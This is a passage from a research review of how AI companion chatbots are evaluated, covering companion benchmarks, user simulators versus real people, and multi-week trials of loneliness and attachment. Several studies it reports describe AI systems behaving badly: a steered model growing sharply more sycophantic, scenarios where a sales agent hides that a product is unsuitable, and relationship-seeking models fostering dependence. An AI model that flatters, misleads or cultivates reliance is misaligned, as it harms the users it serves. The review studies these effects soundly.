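Models that score well on one of the ten capabilities also tend to score well on the others. In English, each capability has a correlation of at least 0.96 with the average of the other nine. CompanionBench can distinguish a warm reply from a useful one within a conversation, as it does with the bride, but few models score well on one quality and badly on the other. Either the skills really do go together, or a judge with a favorable overall impression of a conversation gives it higher scores on every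 capability.

CompanionBench tests resistance to sycophancy mainly through its rating for calibrated challenge, which judges give only when users condemn themselves as a whole, for instance by saying "I'm worthless". A sycophantic reply agrees, while a good one acknowledges the disappointment and then questions whether one setback justifies the verdict. This situation arose in only 32 to 147 of each model's 500 English conversations. A user who unfairly blames a friend for everything would not trigger the rating, even though agreeing with that user could do lasting harm. The judges also do not rate factual accuracy, so a model could give false information about a medicine without losing marks for accuracy.

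ECBench, the benchmark in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, separates these qualities less well. It uses adult attachment theory, which describes people by their anxiety about rejection and their avoidance of closeness. People low on both are called secure, and those who are anxious but not avoidant are called preoccupied. On a standard 36-item questionnaire, 26 of 32 models scored as secure and the other six as preoccupied.

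Answers to a questionnaire may not match behaviour, so the researchers also had ten models and prompted variants play friends or couples in conversation. The conversations, which typically lasted about nine turns, covered four kinds of situation: emotional support, shared tasks, conflicts and advice about other people. The scores are averages of eleven ratings from 1 to 5, some given by the party who opened the conversation and some by an outside judge.

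GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the oldest models in the study, scored highest, at 4.45, when prompted to behave securely. Without such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.03 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 3.87, though DeepSeek's score rose to 4.34 when it was prompted to be preoccupied. Several ratings reward closeness, such as how willing the partner is to continue and how little distance the model keeps. A companion that worries about rejection may be attentive over nine turns but become exhausting over a year. All ten versions scored lower on finding a solution than on emotional support, so the benchmark distinguishes comfort from practical help. None of its ratings covers sycophancy, and a model that agreed with everything could do well on most of them.

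### Real conversations over months

In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released the conversations of ten people who had used an AI companion for up to 120 days. The 27,218 messages are real, but the researchers reworded them for anonymity. In one of the tasks, a model reads the history up to a given message and writes a reply. The researchers compare this reply with a reference reply and with the earlier messages that the reference reply draws on.

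In a random sample, only 3.4% of the messages needed information from outside the current thread. This partly supports short tests, since a model with no long-term memory could handle nearly all of these messages. But when people did refer further back, the relevant message was typically more than 2,000 messages earlier. A search limited to the most recent messages turned up the necessary information in 95.9% of all cases, but in just 2.2% of those where it lay far back. Someone who mentions a brother's death in March may write only "It's his birthday" in June. If a companion failed to understand, the average score over all messages would barely change, but the person would notice. People may also refer back less often to a companion they expect to forget.

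The models had trouble judging when the past mattered. When the researchers labelled the same messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages", the models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when nothing called for it. They also attributed traits to people that the conversations did not support. Both faults could make a companion seem intrusive or presumptuous, and a test that only rewards recall would miss them. However, the evidence comes from only ten people, two of whom wrote or received 73% of the messages.

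### Preferences that change

Remembering what a user said can also mislead a companion if the user's preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months of conversation for each of 360 users. One user at first likes to explore questions through Socratic discussion. She then becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct frameworks, but never states this new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose, from five replies, the one that suits her current preference.

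The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, partly because the researchers kept only questions that all five models on a panel had answered wrongly without the history. At least three of those five were also among the 25. On average, the models did 2.7 points worse on preferences that had changed than on those that had not. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated one 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. Changes in preference had a consistent but small effect, and most of the models' difficulty had another cause.

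In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full six months of conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Even with all the relevant information, then, the models failed to infer what the life event meant for the person. Given the life-event conversation and the earlier preference, a majority of three human annotators identified the new preference in 52 of 60 cases, though they chose between named preferences, which is easier than choosing between replies.

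However, an assistant is often right to be cautious about updating its view of a user's preferences. Li and colleagues also had 160 people rate their preferences before and after planned events over 13 weeks. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large changes in several related preferences, so an assistant that assumed new tastes after every promotion or house move would usually be wrong. A considerate person would ask whether the user's tastes had changed, but the multiple-choice format does not allow this.

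### Feelings that carry over

Sentipolis, the simulation by Fu and colleagues, models changes in the characters' feelings directly. Each of its 25 characters has an emotional state made up of three numbers from −1 to 1, for pleasure, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Conversations change these numbers, and time moves them back towards zero:

s(t + Δt) = s(t) · 2^(−Δt/T).

The half-life T is two hours. A character who is upset after a quarrel at eight in the morning keeps about 89% of the feeling twenty minutes later, but less than 2% by eight in the evening if nothing else happens. Memories also store the emotion that went with them, so recalling the quarrel can bring some of the feeling back.

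Ratings of emotional continuity were roughly twice as high for characters with an emotional state as for those without one. Empathy rose by 21.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 28.3% for GPT-5.2, but fell by 5.6% for a Grok model. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model attending too closely to its own emotional state may respond less to its partner's. This limits how well the results apply to assistants. Lingering hurt makes a character more lifelike, but a companion needs to keep track of the user's feelings and would be worse at its job if it stayed offended. The simulation also has no human users, and its two-hour emotional half-life is more realistic for irritation than for grief.

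These tests cover either a long period or the effects of a model's own behaviour on a person. In RealCompanion and HorizonBench, the model answers after reading months of conversations it took no part in, so it did nothing to win or lose the person's trust. In CompanionBench, the model's behaviour affects what the user says next, but only for 20 turns. A test of emotional alignment would have to cover both, with the same model dealing with the consequences of what it said weeks before.

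### Letting the person decide

Most of these benchmarks also use a judge model or a written key to decide what the person needed. *Introducing AttuneBench*, a post by the benchmark's makers, argues that only the participant in a conversation knows what they felt and what response they wanted. *AttuneBench* (2026) therefore consists of 200 real conversations, with records of how the participants' moods changed and how the replies they received compared with those they would have preferred.

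On its results site, AttuneBench reports that models rank differently on different measures, and advises against relying on the combined score. CompanionBench, by contrast, found that models rank in much the same order on all ten capabilities. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, and some of AttuneBench's ranking differences may be noise from a small set of conversations. But judge models supplied CompanionBench's ratings, while AttuneBench's main measures rely on human annotations, so judge models may blur distinctions that matter to people. AttuneBench also uses a judge model to rate the new replies that the tested models draft.

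## Whether test scores predict results with people

AttuneBench uses real conversations, but the people in them never read the replies that the tested model writes. Several research groups have used the same model or the same task both in a test and with human partners, mostly on tasks less personal than companionship.

### A repeated game with people

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Elif Akata and colleagues first tested GPT-4 against scripts and other models, and then against people. One of their games is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second 7, and the other reverses this, so the players can split the points fairly by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that favoured it, even against a script that alternated between the two. When the researchers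 asked it to predict the script's next move, it was correct from the fifth round on. When they had it make that prediction before each choice, it began to take turns.

They then recruited 195 people, who each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. Some played against plain GPT-4 and the others against the version that predicted their move before choosing its own. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched choices with the predicting version more often (a regression coefficient of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.51) and scored more points. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with that version (0.24, from 0.05 to 0.42), but people's scores did not reliably differ. If these coefficients are log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of matching were about 39% higher and the odds of mutual cooperation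 about 27% higher.

A remedy found with a simple script also worked with people, which counts in favour of short tests. But the experiment compares two versions of a single model from 2023, so short tests could still rank many models wrongly. The researchers also didn't test forgiveness with people, although it matters most for lasting cooperation. Against a script that defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It became more forgiving when told in the prompt that the other player could make mistakes. Human partners also make mistakes, but nobody tried that prompt with them.

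### The same scenes with simulated and real users

Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, 2026) came closer to checking SOTOPIA itself, because they used its software and a model judge based on its scales. They ran 2,000 conversations between GPT-4o and a simulated user, then had 290 people take the user's part in the same five scenes. In two scenes, a job candidate bargains with an AI hiring manager over salary and starting date. In the other three, the AI has a reason to hide something, such as a sales agent that gains by not mentioning that a product is unsuitable. The researchers varied the AI's warmth, expertise and other traits, including transparency, which meant showing the user some of the AI's private reasoning.

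In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality influenced the results most. With real people, the AI's traits mattered more, and transparency mattered most. In the sales scene, transparency lowered the judge's rating of the AI's truthfulness when the user was simulated but raised it when the user was a person. But the people themselves found the transparent AI less truthful, perhaps because they could read its reasons for misleading them. In a scene where the AI concealed its interests to make a professional connection, warmth raised the judge's rating of how well the conversation met its goals but lowered the users' own rating.

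Some of these contrasts are weakly supported. Half of the simulated users were disagreeable, but only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, so personality had less chance to matter. Each scene had 58 participants split among five versions of the AI, about a dozen per version, and the method of causal analysis gives no significance test for individual effects. The overall agreement between the model judge and users does not depend on such small groups, and it was positive but mostly weak. Since SOTOPIA usually relies on a model judge, this weak agreement is a reason to doubt that its scores reflect what a human partner would report.

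### How simulators differ from people

The most detailed comparison of simulators with people comes from customer service. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests about flights or shop orders, and a program checks whether the company's records are correct at the end. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 of these tasks. Even the best simulator fell well short of people on the paper's index of realism. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

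The simulators made the assistant's job easier than people did. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. A simulator tends to give its name, email address and order number at once, while a person may say only that they need help with a return. People also complained more when things went wrong. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. A prompt based on these findings improved some features of GPT-5-mini's imitation but made it less lifelike overall (its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6).

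An inflated success rate would do little harm if the ranking of agents stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues can't tell whether it would, because their main experiment used one agent. They also warn that the gaps they found may not extend to open-ended social interaction.

Simulators can also err by different amounts for different users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that the simulated user had never completed in five runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. Chance would produce some of this, because five runs give only a rough measure of a task's difficulty. Chance is a harder explanation to support for the differences between groups. Speakers of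 Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4%, and simulated and human results differed by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A companion that does well with a simulator might therefore serve some people much worse than others.

Conversation tests face another problem if simulated users talk too readily. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests assistants in interactive worlds, found that simulated users spoke and responded much more often than people, who mostly worked in silence. Someone who stops confiding may also go silent, and a test whose simulated user always keeps talking would miss this.

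Training with better user simulators seems to produce better assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. After training with a model that had only been told to act as a user, the assistant won 50.6% of comparisons with its untrained self, no better than chance. After training with a simulator tuned on real users' messages, it won 58.1%. On a separate benchmark, the assistant trained with the tuned simulator had its largest advantage over the other in creative writing and role-play, with no clear difference in mathematics or coding. This suggests that a realistic simulator matters most where there is no single right answer, as in companionship.

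CompanionBench trains its simulator partly on real messages, and this result supports that choice. But UserLM-8B, an existing simulator of the same kind as Suh and colleagues' better one, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below several models that were only prompted. Being useful for training a general assistant is evidently different from resembling a customer with detailed instructions, and neither shows how well a simulator imitates someone in distress.

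Results with simulated users sometimes hold with people. In *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025), people took over one collaborator's role in 100 tasks where an agent collects information from several colleagues. They wrote slightly longer answers and asked more questions than the simulated colleagues, but the agent, GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well with them or slightly better. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that strategies for asking questions carried over from simulated users to people, although people answered fewer questions than expected. In both studies the user mainly had to supply information, which is easier to imitate than deciding whether to trust someone.

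### A medical trial

The largest of these human trials concerned medical advice and was led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each one or two of ten written cases. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide how urgently to seek help, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

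The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full case. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, but participants included one in their answers less than 34.5% of the time. The group without an assistant did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups judged urgency about equally well.

Information was lost in both directions between people and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person began by giving the model only part of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were right. People were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

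Two common tests, benchmark questions and simulated patients, did not predict how well people did when using the models. The researchers picked 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, to match the ten cases. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the matching questions while people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants, and their results did not show which cases people would find hard. The regression slope would have been 1 if differences between cases in simulation had matched the differences with people. It was between 0.20 and 0.33 for urgency, depending on the model, and close to zero or slightly negative for conditions.

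With ten cases per model, those slopes are imprecise. They also compare cases rather than models, and three models are too few to tell whether a test would misrank them. The trial is strong evidence that a high exam score does not guarantee good results for users, but much weaker evidence that the model with the highest score is the wrong choice.

The result may not fully apply to social skill. A medical case has a right answer, which the model may know but still has to get across. When someone wants comfort, the reply itself may be what helps, so there may be no later step where its value is lost. The participants were also acting out written cases, without pain or fear, and the models date from 2024. On the other hand, the trouble often began when people left out something important, and people talking about their marriage or grief probably leave out more on purpose.

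### Spreading a task over several turns

People often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces to test how much this lowers a model's performance. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per turn.

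Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns. Models that received all the pieces in a single list kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording was not the main cause. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, splitting the instruction into just two pieces was enough to lower scores. This failure therefore doesn't require long-term interaction, and a test of a few turns can detect it.

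Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and split the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly the result of a good run, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, guess missing details, and then build on those guesses.

The models ranked in roughly the same order despite the drop. On the five tasks that all 15 models completed, the rank correlation between their single-turn and multi-turn averages, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.90, or about 0.75 without the four weakest models. A developer choosing among these models by single-turn score would have overestimated the multi-turn performance of all of them but usually picked one of the better ones.

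Newer models have the same problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drops ranged from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok lost more than Luna despite having the highest single-turn score. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found an average drop of 11.7% when ten models answered questions with the help of retrieved documents. Luna ranked first on complete questions and was still first after the drop. Gemma-4-31B ranked fifth on complete questions but lost less than a point, which left it level with a model that had scored about five points higher on them.

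*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar pattern with real patients' questions. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question in a thread to 59.0 on the third, and its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. Later questions may be harder, though. Laban and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their study by using the same task in both conditions.

Part of the damage comes from the model's own earlier replies. Li and colleagues replayed conversations with each of those replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks marked right or wrong, this corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. Similarly, in *The Memory Curse*, replacing a record of betrayals restored cooperation.

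In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss in performance to miscommunication rather than a lack of ability. They added a step that rewrites vague requests as explicit instructions, which reduced the loss considerably. Laban and colleagues had found that repeating all the earlier instructions at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well short of the 93.0 it reached with complete instructions. Miscommunication and a lack of ability may both contribute. Restating the request would help less in emotional support, because people often don't know at the start what they want from the conversation.

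### Which links researchers have measured

| Score | Outcome compared with it | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Answers of people using the model | Bean and colleagues | Largely unrelated across cases |
| Success with simulated users | Success with people | Zhou and colleagues; Seshadri and colleagues; Bean and colleagues | Often too high, with errors that vary by task and user |
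| Model judge's ratings | Users' own ratings | Cohen and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Weak agreement in the first; judge too generous about quality in the second |
| Improvement with scripted or simulated partners | Improvement with people | *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*; Suh and colleagues | Carried over in the first; depended on the simulator in the second |
| Single-turn score | Multi-turn score with simulated users | Laban and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Handa and Azad | Large drops in many models; order partly preserved |

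None of these studies ranked a large set of models on a social benchmark and then ranked them again by how they did with human partners. The human participants also interacted with the model in only one session, so the results cannot show whether a good first conversation predicts good later ones.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper check than repeating a whole benchmark with people. Researchers could compare many agents using simulators, have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. Makers of companion benchmarks could do the same with a few dozen of their scenarios, provided the participants bring their own problems.

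## Studies that follow people for days or weeks

Some researchers have asked people to talk to a model every day for up to four weeks. They measured how the conversations felt, how attached people became and whether they ended up less lonely.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the trial most relevant to short tests, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how relationship-seeking a model was, meaning how strongly it invited a personal bond by joking, claiming feelings, disclosing things about itself and taking an interest in the user. In the main study, 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census, signed up for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second study, 1,506 other people had one session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without further contact.

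### Steering a model's manner

Telling a model in its prompt to be warm or distant is an unreliable basis for a month-long experiment, because a user can talk it out of the role. Kirk and colleagues steered the model instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these on to the next layer. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector v, to the activations at one layer:

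activations + λv.

When the multiplier λ is 0, the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it more relationship-seeking, negative values make it more formal and distant, and values further from 0 have a stronger effect. Each participant talked to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

To find v, the researchers generated about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. For any reply r, let G(r) be the logarithm of how many times likelier the model is to produce r with steering than without it. Training looks for the v that minimises the average of

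−log σ(dβ[G(seeking reply) − G(avoiding reply)]).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β is a constant, and d is randomly set to +1 or −1. When d is +1, training adds the vector, and the quantity shrinks as the seeking reply gains more probability than the avoiding one. When d is −1, training subtracts the vector, and the quantity shrinks as the avoiding reply gains more. The same vector can therefore push the model toward either kind of reply.

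In a calibration study, 297 people rated how relationship-seeking the model seemed. Their ratings rose linearly with λ, and the model's replies stayed about as coherent. Steering also kept working when simulated users asked the model to change its manner midway. The steered model's score on a ten-point scale changed by less than 0.25, while the scores of models that had only been prompted dropped by about 4 points.

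But the vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's average score on a sycophancy test rose steadily from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a range slightly wider than the one used in the trial. Participants who liked the warmer versions may have liked them partly because those versions agreed with them more.

The study also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal and emotional topics or debate UK policy, and to talk with a model with or without access to summaries of their earlier conversations.

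### How an 11-point lead shrank

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may enjoy each cigarette less than the last and still crave the next one. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation to rate how engaging and how likeable the model was, each from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was how sad participants felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over.

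In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). After that, ratings of the seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so the gap closed by 0.36 points each time. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, this comes to

11 − 19 × 0.36 ≈ 4.2 points.

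Ratings of helpfulness showed nothing similar. The two kinds of model scored almost the same, and the difference stayed stable throughout the month.

From this, the researchers conclude that short-term preferences, which developers commonly use in training, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. They are right about the size of its advantage, which would look more than two and a half times as large in a one-session test as it was in the fourth week. But approval of the seeking versions fell by only about 3 points out of 100, and slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap came from people rating the avoiding versions more highly over time.

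The order did not change either. People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging after one session and still did after twenty, so a developer choosing on that basis would have picked the same kind at either point. The two trends would cross about 12 sessions later if both continued in a straight line, but nobody knows whether they would continue that way. For ranking models by how engaging they are, the trial supports a milder criticism than the one critics make. It suggests that short tests exaggerate differences between models without reversing them.

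The results by conversation topic show more clearly how a first session can mislead. Emotional conversations began 2.6 points more engaging than political ones but lost 0.22 points a session relative to them, so the fitted trend puts them about 1.6 points behind by the twentieth session. They also became less helpful relative to political conversations. A single session would have suggested that people prefer to talk to the model about their feelings, but over the month emotional conversations were no more engaging than political ones.

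Appeal peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1. The researchers scored 100 models and found that the median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a λ of about 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

### Attachment without better health

Relationship-seeking versions also made people more attached. Compared with the avoiding versions, they raised sadness at the end of the week by 6.0 points, the feeling of being understood by 10.3, and reliance on the model by 2.7. Over the month, sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7. Both trends were steeper for the more relationship-seeking versions.

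Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting that grows while liking fades. But sadness rose mainly in the final week. The survey asked whether participants were sad that their conversations were finished "this week", and on the fourth Friday they were also about to lose daily access to the model. The increase may therefore reflect sadness about losing that access more than a craving that had built up over the month.

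People's predictions about their own future behavior are better evidence. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking version, people rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship than those who had used a relationship-avoiding version. In the single-session study, the difference a month later was only 1.3 points and not statistically significant. This suggests that repeated use creates a demand that one conversation does not. However, the single-session group answered after a month away from the model, while the four-week group answered on their last day with it, so recency may explain part of the difference.

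The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting went up or down. Both rose for 45.2%. Another 23.0% wanted the model more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of an avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. When they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version to people who debated politics with an avoiding one, the estimate was one more person for every 11. The sorting ignores the size of each change and relies on the same question about sadness, so these figures are much weaker evidence of dependence than the term "dependency forming" suggests.

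In a final behavioural test, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. In the four-week study 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice those in the single-session study. If the 44% is taken at face value, roughly 28% said goodbye after one session. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer study, and relationship-seeking versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding ones.

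This attachment did not come with better emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and social contact). The estimated effect of relationship-seeking was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out any large effect of a model's warmth over a month. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this benefit also shrank over time.

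The broader conclusion that four weeks of AI use brought no benefit is less certain, because the trial did not randomly assign a group to go without AI. The only available comparison is with participants in the single-session study. People who debated politics for four weeks had slightly better emotional health than those participants, and people who discussed their feelings had about the same. Within the four-week study, which assigned topics at random, emotional topics led to slightly worse emotional health than political ones (−0.06 standard deviations).

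Participants noticed when the model could recall earlier conversations, but memory did not make it more engaging, more helpful or better for their health. They rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for versions without memory. Benchmarks that test recall over many sessions may therefore measure something people notice but do not benefit from much, at least when the memory consists of summaries.

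### The same 981 people, analysed twice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT in four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, and to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but these problems may have led them to use it more.

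Two later papers examine whom the same participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people often come to rely on AI for support without seeking it, for example by venting about a colleague while getting help with an email. The full analysis is in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Participants answered separately for AI and for humans, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

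| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, start to end | Would choose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

So the assigned topic affected this outcome, although it had no significant effect on those Fang and colleagues reported. The free-choice group fits the argument about stumbling particularly well. Its preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's, even though only 9.6% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group.

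However, even before the study, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap. Dropout could explain it, because people who disliked discussing private matters with a chatbot may have left the personal group. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis includes only the 981 who met all its requirements. The statistical model adjusts for people's initial preference for AI, but not for everything else that may have made them stay.

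The word "dependence" in the earlier paper's title also goes beyond this evidence. The paper's figures are stated preferences, and even at the end of the study, far more people in the personal group said they would choose a human than an AI. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may not match what people do.

They also examined which features of the conversations were associated with the change. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, and expressions of empathy by the chatbot were the strongest predictor of no longer choosing a human. Benchmarks such as CompanionBench reward both kinds of reply. These are only correlations, and people who share more problems will also receive more sympathy. Still, a reply that deserves a high score might, if repeated daily, draw someone away from their friends.

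### Trials that measured loneliness

The largest trial, conducted in France, is reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). Half the participants agreed to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier and more depressed, reported lower life satisfaction and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in Fortune, gives the number of participants as 12,365 and adds that people in the first group found their conversations pleasant. Critics of short tests would expect this combination of pleasant conversations and worse results.

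Before the trial, the researchers suggested in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), that daily conversations with AI might help people express their worries and feel supported, or might encourage them to dwell on problems. AI might also replace time with other people, or give users the confidence to seek out company. The results favour the pessimistic explanations but do not distinguish between them. The researchers did not see any conversations. No group spent a few minutes a day writing about personal matters without AI, so some of the harm may have come from being told to go over one's concerns every day.

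A smaller trial did include such a group. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues followed 296 students in their first term at university for two weeks. Some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam every day, some texted another student they had not chosen, and some wrote a short journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. According to PsyPost, the chatbot group ended up as lonely as the students who wrote one sentence a day, although texting Sam briefly improved their mood.

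UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to offer care in return when they were talking to a person, and Li suggests that being able to do so is part of what eases loneliness. Students paired with a person were also the most likely to keep texting after the study. A test that scores only the model's replies misses the care that users offer. However, the trial did not show that giving care caused the difference in loneliness, and being able to meet the other student on campus may also have played a part.

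Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Among Replika users, those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends. People who began the study wanting more company also tended to see it as more humanlike. However, this analysis counted good and bad effects alike, and nobody randomly assigned people to see the chatbot as humanlike.

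### Evidence that companions help

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested companions in single sessions and over a week. In one experiment, a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In the week-long experiment, which also had a control group, the companion consistently reduced loneliness. People underestimated how much it would help. Further tests suggested that it worked mainly by making people feel heard.

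These experiments measured loneliness before and after people used the companion, so they show short-term relief, which may not lead to any improvement over a month. Li's students also felt better just after texting the chatbot, and Kirk's participants felt better after talking to a relationship-seeking model. Making a lonely evening easier is worthwhile even if the person is just as lonely four weeks later, but a developer who measured only that evening could easily mistake the relief for a lasting improvement.

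A newer system produced a more encouraging trend. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used PAIR, a companion built mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, for 14 days. They described something that had happened to them, then rated their mood before and after a brief conversation with the companion. Every evening, a smaller model summarised the day, including the user's corrections and which advice had helped, for use in later sessions.

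Over 1,093 sessions, the average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Ratings of how well PAIR understood people began high and did not reliably change. Mood improved most in sessions that people began in a bad mood, but some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because low moods tend to lift.

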